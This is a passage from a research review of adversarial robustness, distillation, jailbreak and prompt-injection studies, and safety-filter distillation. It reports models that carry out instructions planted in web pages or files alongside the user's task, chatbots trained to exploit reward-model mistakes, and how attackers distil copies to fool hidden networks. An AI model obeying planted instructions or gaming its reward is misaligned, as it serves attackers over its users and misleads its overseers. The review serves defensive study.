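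The memorised noise also harms the student on other inputs. The student's robust error on new inputs with the common signal tends to zero under the good teacher but stays at about a half or more under the bad one. Even though the bad teacher's student has learned the common signal, an attacker can drown it out by adding a little of the memorised noise to a new input. Adversarial training with true labels fails in the same way, because true labels are completely certain, unless there are no inputs with the rare signal, in which case it succeeds.

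The result fits the earlier argument about the law of robustness, that a student copying an uncertain label doesn't need to memorise noise. But the proof's conditions are unrealistic. It needs the data to have roughly as many dimensions as the square of the number of training examples, which for CIFAR-10 would be 2.5 billion, while each image has only 3,072. A real small network is also unlikely to be completely unable to detect a feature that a larger one uses. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether it matters in practice.

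### Tests on real images

Lee and Chung ran several such experiments with ResNet-18. In the most direct one, they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left the rest correct. The network still learned the shuffled labels for nearly all of those images, and its robust accuracy on the test set rose and fell almost exactly as it had with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images seriously reduced robust accuracy. The network had evidently been learning nothing useful from the unlearnable images.

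They also replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. Robustness got worse under adversarial training and under a confident teacher, but stayed stable under an uncertain one. With the uncertain teacher, the student never reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images, as expected if it was not fitting the unlearnable ones.

The next table shows how four robust teachers affected a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. Entropy, −Σ p · ln p over the teacher's probabilities p, measures the teacher's uncertainty. It is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely.

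| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | 56.9% | 1.91 | 55.5% |
| 267 million | 64.2% | 1.58 | 53.5% |
| 366 million | 73.7% | 0.87 | 44.4% |
| 36 million | 63.4% | 0.20 | 41.9% |

The teachers' scores come from AutoAttack and the students' apparently from a weaker attack, so it is safer to compare students only with each other. The 366-million-parameter teacher is the record holder from Bartoldson and colleagues, but its student scored 11 points lower than the student of the least robust teacher. The smallest teacher produced the worst student, so teacher size can't explain the differences between these students. Ranking the teachers by their uncertainty does give the correct order of their students' robustness.

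As the theory predicts, the four students were within two points of each other when the attacker's limit was 2/255 and hardly any images were unlearnable.

The pattern also held across five distillation methods, including ARD and RSLAD, when Lee and Chung tested the students with AutoAttack. A teacher with 66.1% robust accuracy and an entropy of 0.06 produced students with robust accuracies of 38.4% to 43.9%. A less robust teacher, with 57.7% and an entropy of 1.88, produced students with 48.7% to 52.7%. An entropy of 0.06 corresponds to roughly a 99-to-1 split between two answers, and 1.88 to an even split among six or seven.

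Part of the gap comes from training for too long. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points between their peak robustness and the end of training, while students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.5. Stopping each student at its peak would have roughly halved the gap, but the confident teacher would still have been the worse choice.

### A rule for choosing a teacher

Lee and Chung turn this into a test that needs only one extra small network:

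1. Give a small reference network ordinary adversarial training, and stop when its robust accuracy peaks.
2. Collect the training images that it still gets wrong under attack.
3. Show attacked versions of those images to each candidate teacher, and choose the one with the highest average entropy.

Across 19 public networks, the entropy of the teacher's predictions was strongly correlated with the robustness of the resulting student. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not help identify good teachers. This evidence is only a correlation, and the networks also differ in training data and method. Entropy can't be the only requirement, since a teacher whose predictions were uncertain on every image would teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers that were already more robust than the student could become through adversarial training alone.

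The rule also limits what we can expect from distillation. The best teacher for a small network has low confidence on the images the small network can't handle, so the student does well partly because the teacher passes on only some of what it has learned. None of these students came close to the strongest teacher's 73.7%.

### DARD

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, changed the labels in another way. They showed the teacher both the clean and attacked versions of each image and averaged the two sets of probabilities, hoping to preserve accuracy on both. The student then trained only on attacked images. They also used a new attack, which at first concentrates on images the student still classifies correctly and later gives more weight to those it already gets wrong.

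On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 student reached 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.6% for adversarial training without a teacher and 45.8% for their own run of ARD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 23.4%, 20.9% and 21.5%. The gains are modest, and the CIFAR-10 score is below the 49.2% that Zi and colleagues got from the same design without a separate teacher. A version also trained on clean images was more accurate on them but fell to 42.6% under AutoAttack.

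Zou and colleagues give no robustness figures for their teacher, a ResNet-56, so their results are weak evidence about whether the student inherited its resistance to attack. They describe the method as transferring robustness from large networks to compact ones, but the usual ResNet-56 for images of this size has under a million parameters, despite its many layers. If they used that version, the teacher was less than a tenth the size of the student.

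### When the attacker does the distilling

When an attacker distils a copy of a hidden network, the copy only has to be similar enough to the original near one input that an alteration which fools the copy also fools the original. It doesn't have to be robust or match the original everywhere, so it is much easier to build than a student that resists every permitted alteration.

The attack by Lukyanov and colleagues improves the student, a copy of the target, each time the attack fails. If an altered image fools the student but not the target, they add the image and the target's answer to the student's training data, train another student and attack again. The student therefore becomes most accurate in the area the attacker is searching.

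They prove that this eventually produces an image that fools both networks. The proof assumes that each student closely matches the target on all the images collected so far, that the difference between the two networks doesn't change too sharply between nearby images, and that the attack on the student always succeeds. All the altered images lie within a fixed distance of the original, so some of them must eventually be very close together. A student that matches the target on one of these images will nearly match it on a later one close to it.

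The proof doesn't establish how many rounds this takes. Each round requires more answers from the target, so a company that limits queries could still stop the attack before it succeeds. The company could also stop it by returning only the final answer, since this method needs the target's full set of probabilities.

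## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Most of the evidence on size so far comes from image classifiers with at most about a billion parameters. Language models span a much wider range, and some developers release families of models that share a design but differ in size, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two such families.

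Pythia is a family of ten models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The versions they attacked have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, so the largest is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. The other family, Qwen2.5, performs better on ordinary tests, but its developer has published less about how it was trained. The Qwen2.5 models they used have between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters.

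They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer and training it on 20,000 labelled examples per task. There were six tasks:

- whether an email is spam
- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether a typed password matches the stored one
- which of two words is longer

A seventh task used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and measured how often an attack got a model to answer a harmful request it had refused.

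Each attack adds a short string of text to the input. One uses random tokens, one chooses tokens using the model's gradients, and one searches for them without gradients. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack. On unaltered emails, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%, so differences under attack on the spam task reflect little difference in ordinary ability.

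### Size without adversarial training

For Pythia models without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word length task.

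Size made less difference in Qwen2.5. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and the results on helpfulness were unclear.

Some of this variation is chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier preview of the work, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, collected several copies of each from the last 3% of its original training, and turned each copy into a classifier. For the larger of these models, copies of the same model differed widely in robustness. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase, so comparing just two models gives weak evidence about the effect of size.

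Training data may help explain the smaller gap in Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues estimate that the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as any Pythia model. Larger models had written much of that text. Howe and colleagues suspect that this data helped the small models catch up, which would support the idea that data and a kind of indirect distillation can replace size. But they didn't test this, and the smaller gap could also reflect the much narrower range of sizes among the Qwen2.5 models.

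The effect of the attacker's compute was far more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker who spent 100 times as much compute would multiply the odds by ten. An attack that had worked 1% of the time would then work about 9% of the time, and with another hundredfold increase it would work about half the time.

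Extra compute usually helped the attacker less against larger models, but there were exceptions. On spam, for example, the attack without gradients gained more from extra compute against larger models.

### Fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues then gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unaltered data. They made the attack stronger from round to round because the models soon learned to resist the weaker version.

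On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered text generally stayed the same or improved. So even the smallest model could learn to resist this attack, unlike the tiny digit-recognition network of Mądry and colleagues, which failed at adversarial training.

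Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more compute, because both the attacks and the training in each round take compute in proportion to the model's size. One round for the largest Pythia model takes about as much compute as 1,500 rounds for the smallest, and its advantage per round was nowhere near large enough to make up for that. In these experiments, 60 rounds for the smallest model took less than 1% of the compute of five rounds for the largest.

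At equal training compute, the smaller model is more robust to the attack it trained on. The 2024 preview had suggested the opposite, because larger models levelled off at lower attack success rates after 30 rounds. Howe and colleagues warned at the time that the small models had used much less compute and might catch up if trained for more rounds.

The better model size depends on whether compute or attack examples are scarce. If a program generates the attacks, producing more examples takes only compute, and a small model can make up for learning slowly by training for longer. If skilled people have to write each attack, examples are harder to get, and a large model learns more from each one.

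The attacker also took the same number of steps against every model in the comparison, so it used about 1,500 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. If the attacker's compute were also equal across models, the small model's advantage would shrink or possibly disappear.

### When the attack changes

During adversarial training, the added text always came at the end of the input. Howe and colleagues also ran new attacks on each model with the text in other places. When they put it about 90% of the way through an email, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance. The smaller ones improved more slowly with further training, and some stopped improving. When the added text came first, adversarial training gave no model reliable protection, whatever its size. They ran this last test only once per model because it took so much compute.

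The model size needed to handle the moved text depends on the task. Every Qwen2.5 model handled it on the spam task, but the one with 0.5 billion parameters failed on the harder task of judging harmlessness.

A model might learn to treat odd text as suspect only when it comes at the end of an input. That would explain why moving the text slightly did less damage than moving it to the start. The Go program KataGo similarly learned to handle particular rings of stones but did not learn what they had in common. Larger language models seem to learn a somewhat more general rule, but one still far too narrow to stop an attacker who can choose where to put the text.

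Larger models had no such advantage when only the method of attack changed. Models trained against the gradient attack also resisted a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients, and small models benefited about as much as large ones. Training on random text reduced the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models little. The 2024 preview had reported that only the larger models benefited from this training. The later tests used a much longer gradient attack, which may explain the reversal, but the reversal is still a reason to be cautious about both results.

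### Whether extra compute favours attack or defence

Attackers and defenders can both improve by using more compute, so Howe and colleagues compared how quickly each improves. For each model size, they estimated how much compute an attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted this against the compute the defender had used for adversarial training, using logarithmic scales for both.

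If the resulting line has a slope of s, multiplying the defender's compute by k multiplies the attacker's required compute by k to the power s. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to increase compute by the same factor as the defender. All the slopes were below 1, so if both sides double their compute, the attack success rate rises.

The next table uses invented numbers and a slope of 0.5 to show how a larger model could still help the defender.

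| Invented example | Defender's training compute | Attacker's compute per input for 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ |
| Small model, more training | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| Model 100 times larger | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

If the defender keeps the small model but trains it with 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much compute as before. If the defender uses the same training compute on the larger model, an attack takes half as many steps as against the well-trained small model, but each step requires 100 times as much compute, so the attack requires 50 times as much in total. From the first row to the last, the defender's compute grows 100-fold and the attacker's grows 500-fold.

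Howe and colleagues found that the balance shifted towards the defender as models got larger. They conclude that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training will take more resources to attack than to defend.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this extrapolation. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack was new to the model. The defender's figures also leave out the compute for the model's original training, which is far larger than the compute for adversarial training (in one comparison, adversarial training used 0.001% as much). A defender who has to train a larger model from scratch would therefore need far more compute than the plots suggest. The experiments also attacked each input separately, whereas an attacker who finds one string that works on many inputs needs less compute per input.

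*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports how much compute it took to jailbreak the chat versions of Qwen2.5. A gradient attack needed about 20 times as much compute to break the 7-billion-parameter model as the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model is about 14 times the size, so most of the increase probably comes from each step using more compute rather than from the attack needing many more steps. Another type of jailbreak needed only 2.8 times as much compute for the larger model. The attacks eventually succeeded about equally often at every size, so a larger model mainly protected against attackers with little compute.

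### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. This makes the chatbot an adversary of sorts, because training reinforces any high-scoring answer, including a bad one that exploits a mistake in the reward model.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three had trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers, apparently without adversarial training. In three attacks, a program made small edits to the worse answer, stopping when it outscored the better one or after 512 rounds. A fourth test added an unrelated sentence to a good answer, and the model failed if it gave the new version a higher score.

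Tamber and colleagues trained the model in the last row of the table themselves. They started from the same 3-billion-parameter network as the middle model in the family but used far fewer answer pairs.

| Reward model | Typing errors and shuffled words | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 26 million pairs | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% |
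| 3 billion, 26 million pairs | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion, 26 million pairs | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 billion, smaller data set | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust in the family against all three kinds of edit, and attacks on it took the most edits. The 8-billion-parameter model was no better overall than the 1-billion-parameter model, and it was the most easily fooled by an unrelated sentence. The family had only one model of each size, so accidental differences like those among the Pythia copies could explain the pattern. But the results don't support a steady benefit from size.

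The two 3-billion-parameter models also allow a rough comparison by amount of training data, although Tamber and colleagues did not set out to make one. The model trained on far more data was more robust against every attack, and by a wide margin on two of them. The models probably also differed in data quality and training method, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is about as large as any between the three model sizes.

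Adversarial training made an even larger difference. Training a 3-billion-parameter model heavily against gradient-guided swaps cut that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%, though plausible word swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues also show that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. They attacked a document-search model before and after adversarial training. When the attack had a small search budget, the training seemed to cut its success rate from 72% to 9%. With a larger budget, the success rate fell only from almost 100% to 78%.

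### Separating size from safety training

Commercial chatbots go through safety training, but developers rarely disclose how much. On the refusal task, Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently more robust, which was not true of larger classifiers without adversarial training. They think this is because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. Before the attack, the smallest chat model refused 56% of the harmful requests, while the largest refused 98%.

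In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They found that attack success depends on the gap in ability between the two models and falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Larger models are usually more capable, which should make them harder to attack. But four early Llama models, three of them with 13 billion parameters or fewer, were much harder to attack than their ability predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually strong safety training.

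In more recent jailbreak comparisons, larger models are not consistently harder to attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the larger of seven open models tended to be more robust, but with so few models the trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 30.8% of the time against a Llama model less than half its size. In *JailBound* (2026), a middle-sized model was more vulnerable than both the smaller and larger models in each of three families.

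Much of the newest evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computer tasks with such instructions planted in the material. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but GPT-5-Nano is the small, cheap version of GPT-5.

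| Smaller and larger model | Success against the smaller | Success against the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion and 8 billion | 29.9% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion and 27 billion | 18.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion and 32 billion | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5 | 8.4% | 26.3% |

GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, while GPT-5-Nano did so in only 63%. A less capable model may sometimes be safe only because it can't carry out what the attacker wants.

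Ability can't be the whole explanation, though. The newer GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks as GPT-5 without an attack, but attacks on it succeeded only 12.6% of the time. The two models' rates were closer, at 19.6% and 25.8%, when Nguyen and colleagues judged success with automatic checks instead of a language model.

A warning in the prompt had a larger effect than any of the size differences in the table. On a set of especially successful attacks against five models, explicit instructions to ignore planted commands cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The attacks weren't redesigned to get around the warning, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably succeed more often.

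Other evidence is less favourable to small models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on instructions planted in web pages. Small models followed the instructions 4.2% of the time, large models 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models 0.6% each. Small models were the most vulnerable even though some low rates in the study came from models that failed to produce a usable answer.

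These tests mostly used attacks prepared in advance. People who can see how a model responds and try again are a harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust. Attempts succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the smallest model, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable.

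Across all 13 models, however, the link between capability and robustness was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. Since Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models or the details of their safety training, even the consistent ranking among Claude models can't show how much of the difference comes from size.

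The competition also showed how much a comparison can depend on where the attacks come from. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time when researchers replayed them on other models. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, worked on Opus.

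## What distilled chatbots and safety filters keep from their teachers

Developers usually distil a chatbot by training the student on text that the teacher wrote, not on the teacher's probabilities. The student learns to predict each word of the teacher's answers, so what it learns depends heavily on which questions the developers chose. Safety filters have a much narrower job, and researchers can distil them on the kind of message they will judge. So far, distillation has worked much better for filters than for the safety of chatbots.

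### How DeepSeek made its small reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained it and used its reasoning to train six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The order of the steps matters for safety:

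1. They trained the large model on a few thousand example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers to problems in maths, code and logic.
2. This version of the model wrote several answers, with reasoning, to each of a large set of questions. They kept about 600,000 correct ones.
3. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.
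4. They trained the large model on all 800,000 examples and gave it more reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 of these 1,700 steps included rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

The six students trained for two or three passes on the 800,000 examples from steps 2 and 3. R1's harmlessness training came after those steps, so it couldn't influence the reasoning the students copied. About 49% of the examples were maths and 26% were code. Guo and colleagues list no safety category, although the 22% they call "general" may include some refusals.

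R1 was not a very safe teacher. Guo and colleagues report that R1 by itself responded unsafely to 65% of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-V3. R1's rate falls to 42% when only final answers are counted, because much of the harmful material was in the reasoning. The researchers attribute R1's poor score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, and it did much better on other safety tests.

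### Comparing the students with their starting points

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested all six students in Chinese. One task used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content. The other used risky questions that a model should decline, and measured how often it gave a harmful answer. The study compared each student with the "Instruct" version of the model it was built on, which its developer had trained to follow instructions.

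| Student | Recognises risky content: Instruct model → student | Harmful answers: Instruct model → student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

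Four of the six students were worse than the Instruct model at recognising risky content, and all six were worse at recognising discrimination. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues think the weaker models may have learned something about safety and Chinese from the 800,000 examples.

The table gives a true before-and-after comparison for only one student, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, because it is the only one for which Guo and colleagues list the Instruct version as the starting point. The other five started from versions without Instruct training. When one of these five does worse than the Instruct model, it may be because it never had safety training, rather than because distillation removed it.

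Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared five distilled models with their originals, mostly using versions without instruction training. They also attacked the models by adding misleading text to the end of a request or tampering with the start of the reply. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful.

Distillation helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resist misleading text in the request. The Qwen3 model learned from a later version of R1. On one set of requests, the stronger form of this attack succeeded 16.1% of the time against the original Qwen3 model and 9.0% against the distilled one. When the attack tampered with the reply instead, the rates were nearly the same, at 36.5% for the original and 37.3% for the distilled model.

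The other three models showed almost no improvement, and one of them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, became much easier to attack. Attacks using misleading text in the request succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original model and 58.6% against the distilled one. The comparison may be slightly off, because Li and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as the original while Guo and colleagues list Llama 3.3, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 50 points.

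The choice of starting point helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues found that it had the largest loss of any student, while Li and colleagues found almost no change. Both results make sense if the student had no safety training to lose and learned little about safety from maths and code.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama had safety training. After distillation, it gave half as many harmful answers to ordinary risky questions in Chinese but lost most of its resistance to one kind of attack. The two results come from different languages and tests, but they suggest a distilled model can look safer on ordinary questions while becoming easier to attack.

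R1 and its students can be compared only roughly, using results from different laboratories. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports HarmBench failure rates of 90.0% for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, 79.8% for the 7-billion student, 76.0% for the 8-billion and 77.0% for the 14-billion. All are higher than the 65% that DeepSeek measured for R1, but the two groups used different programs to judge the answers.

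### Adding safety with a thousand examples

Shen and colleagues then tried to make the 7-billion-parameter student safer using only 1,000 examples. They made the examples as follows:

1. An attacking model rewrote a harmful request until DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to DeepSeek-V3, gave a harmful answer.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 then acted as the teacher. It received the successful request, labelled as a jailbreak, and explained what harm the request was hiding, how the disguise worked and why a model should refuse. It then wrote a refusal.
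3. The student trained on the request, the explanation and the refusal.

The explanations averaged about 205 tokens each and totalled about 200,000. The examples DeepSeek had used to distil R1 totalled about 4.3 billion tokens.

They repeated the experiment with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher, and again with the student as its own teacher. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. The last column gives accuracy on school maths problems, to show whether the training harmed ordinary ability.

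| Source of the safety examples | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.75% | 54.20% | 81.96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.25% | 4.40% | 85.44% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 51.25% | 25.80% | 84.38% |
| The student itself | 76.75% | 53.45% | 80.52% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger teachers write better explanations and so produce safer students. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had two other advantages. In the main experiment, the attacks were developed against DeepSeek-V3.2, so its explanations dealt with tricks that had worked on it. The student had also already learned from another DeepSeek model, which may have made DeepSeek-V3.2's style easier to copy. Shen and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in style explains why some Qwen3 students lost ordinary ability after training on DeepSeek's explanations.

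The form of the examples mattered about as much as the teacher. When the student trained on the same requests with only the final refusals, its HarmBench rate was 80.00%, no better than before. Leaving out any one of the explanation's three parts gave a rate of about 53%.

A large teacher isn't always necessary either. In ThinkSafe, an earlier method, the student generates its own safety reasoning. Its HarmBench rate was 48.00%, slightly better than with the 235-billion-parameter teacher. Training the student to begin its reasoning with a fixed refusal gave a rate of 44.25%, but lowered average accuracy on ordinary tests by about five points.

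Model size alone did not determine the result. After training on the same 1,000 examples, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model had a HarmBench rate of 42.00%, while a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a rate of 25.00%, but the smaller model's maths accuracy fell from 72.9% to 62.5%.

### Whether the safer student resists attack

Shen and colleagues also ran four established kinds of jailbreak against the 7-billion-parameter student. The attacks succeeded 30% to 43% of the time before the safety training and about 1% afterwards. But the attack prompts were developed against the student before that training and then replayed, so the attacks weren't adaptive.

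An attacking model that could revise its request up to ten times did better, succeeding 18.0% of the time. That was down from 72.75% before the training, and the attacker needed about twice as many attempts as before. This test is more realistic, but the attacker used the same kinds of disguise as the training examples, and an attacker with new ones might succeed more often.

The same kind of attacker had broken the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 998 of 1,000 requests, usually within a few attempts. The requests and limits were different, but the student seems to resist these attacks better than the teacher does. This is probably because the teacher wrote its explanations after being told that each request was a jailbreak. It could then explain tricks it had just fallen for, and from those explanations the student learned to look for such tricks without being asked.

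The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because its size depends on which program judges the answers. Shen and colleagues used Llama Guard, a family of safety filters, as the main judge and checked it with a second program based on a DeepSeek model. Their labels matched for about 90% of the trained student's answers. But of the untrained student's 400 answers, Llama Guard labeled at least 100 unsafe that the second program labeled safe. The starting rate of 79.75% is therefore probably too high by the second program's standard.

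Another reason for caution is that the established jailbreaks succeeded less often against the untrained student than HarmBench requests did in the main test. The two tests probably scored answers differently.

### Distilling a safety filter

A separate filter can add to a chatbot's own refusals. DeepSeek's online service checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to DeepSeek-V3 for review. According to Guo and colleagues, this cut R1's HarmBench failure rate from 65% to about 11%. However, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive to run, and even a filter with 7 or 8 billion is too large for a phone.

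For HarmAug, Lee and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, into a 435-million-parameter network called DeBERTa. The student reads a request, with or without a chatbot's answer, and estimates the probability that it is harmful. Its loss on each example is

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities) + λ · (student's error on the label)

KL is the same divergence as before, and λ is 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. Suppose the label is "harmful", and the teacher gives that answer a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.6. The divergence is 0.23 and the error on the label is 0.51, so the loss is their average, 0.37.

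In practice, rounding the teacher's probability to 0 or 1 worked best, so all the experiments used it. In the example, the teacher's 0.9 becomes 1, the divergence becomes 0.51 and both terms are the same. The student therefore learned the teacher's classifications but not its confidence. Soft labels carry less information when a filter has only two possible answers, because there is only one wrong answer.

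The public training set, WildGuardMix, didn't contain enough kinds of harmful request, so Lee and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter language model write 100,000 more requests. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each one. The researchers also included each request without an answer, so that the student could learn to judge requests alone. The teacher then labelled all three versions. Grouping similar requests together produced 65 groups from the original data and 332 from the enlarged data.

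### How the small filter scored

They used two measures. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a test contains 100 harmful messages and a filter flags 80 messages, of which 60 are harmful, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. These scores depend on the threshold, which is how suspicious a message must be before the filter flags it. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, does not depend on a single threshold because it averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect filter has an F1 and an AUPRC of 1.

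| Filter | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 0.7080 | 0.7720 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.7479 | not available |
| Aegis-Guard | 7 billion | 0.7040 | 0.7888 |
| Student, public data only | 435 million | 0.7274 | 0.7962 |
| Student, with edited copies of existing messages | 435 million | 0.7133 | 0.8161 |
| Student, with 100,000 synthetic requests | 435 million | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |

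The final student beat its teacher on both averages and had the highest AUPRC of all the filters. WildGuard had a higher F1, but it gives only verdicts, so its AUPRC can't be computed. The student uses about 0.6% as many operations per token as the teacher, and running it on one of the test sets cost about a quarter as much.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between the four test sets. The student's F1 was higher than the teacher's on ToxicChat (0.63 against 0.49) and WildGuardMix (0.76 against 0.69), but lower on OpenAI's moderation set (0.72 against 0.81) and slightly lower on HarmBench. Nearly all of the student's lead in AUPRC comes from ToxicChat, and on the other three sets the two filters were within 0.02 of each other. It is therefore safer to say that the student matches its teacher on most of these tests than that it is generally better.

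### How much came from the teacher

Even without the synthetic requests, the student beat its teacher by 0.019 in F1 and 0.024 in AUPRC. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions would be unlikely to outperform it, so some of this lead probably comes from the labels in the public data. WildGuardMix supplied both the student's training data and one of the four test sets, which may also have helped. Lee and colleagues don't report a student trained on the public labels without a teacher, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of distillation.

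The synthetic requests raised AUPRC by 0.040, far more than it varied between training runs. They raised F1 by only 0.008, about as much as it varied by chance. Simple edits to existing messages, such as replacing or deleting words, gave half the gain in AUPRC but lowered F1. Adding more synthetic requests kept helping up to 100,000, though by less and less.

The model that writes the requests doesn't have to be large. The 2-billion-parameter generator produced a better student than generators with up to 8 billion parameters. This is still a kind of distillation, since the teacher labelled every new example, but the benefit came from having more varied examples to label.

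With the same data, larger students scored higher: AUPRC rose from 0.759 for a DeBERTa model with 71 million parameters to 0.809 with 184 million and 0.836 with 435 million. The design mattered too, since a Qwen2 model with 494 million parameters scored only 0.706, below the smallest DeBERTa.

### What happens when the attack changes

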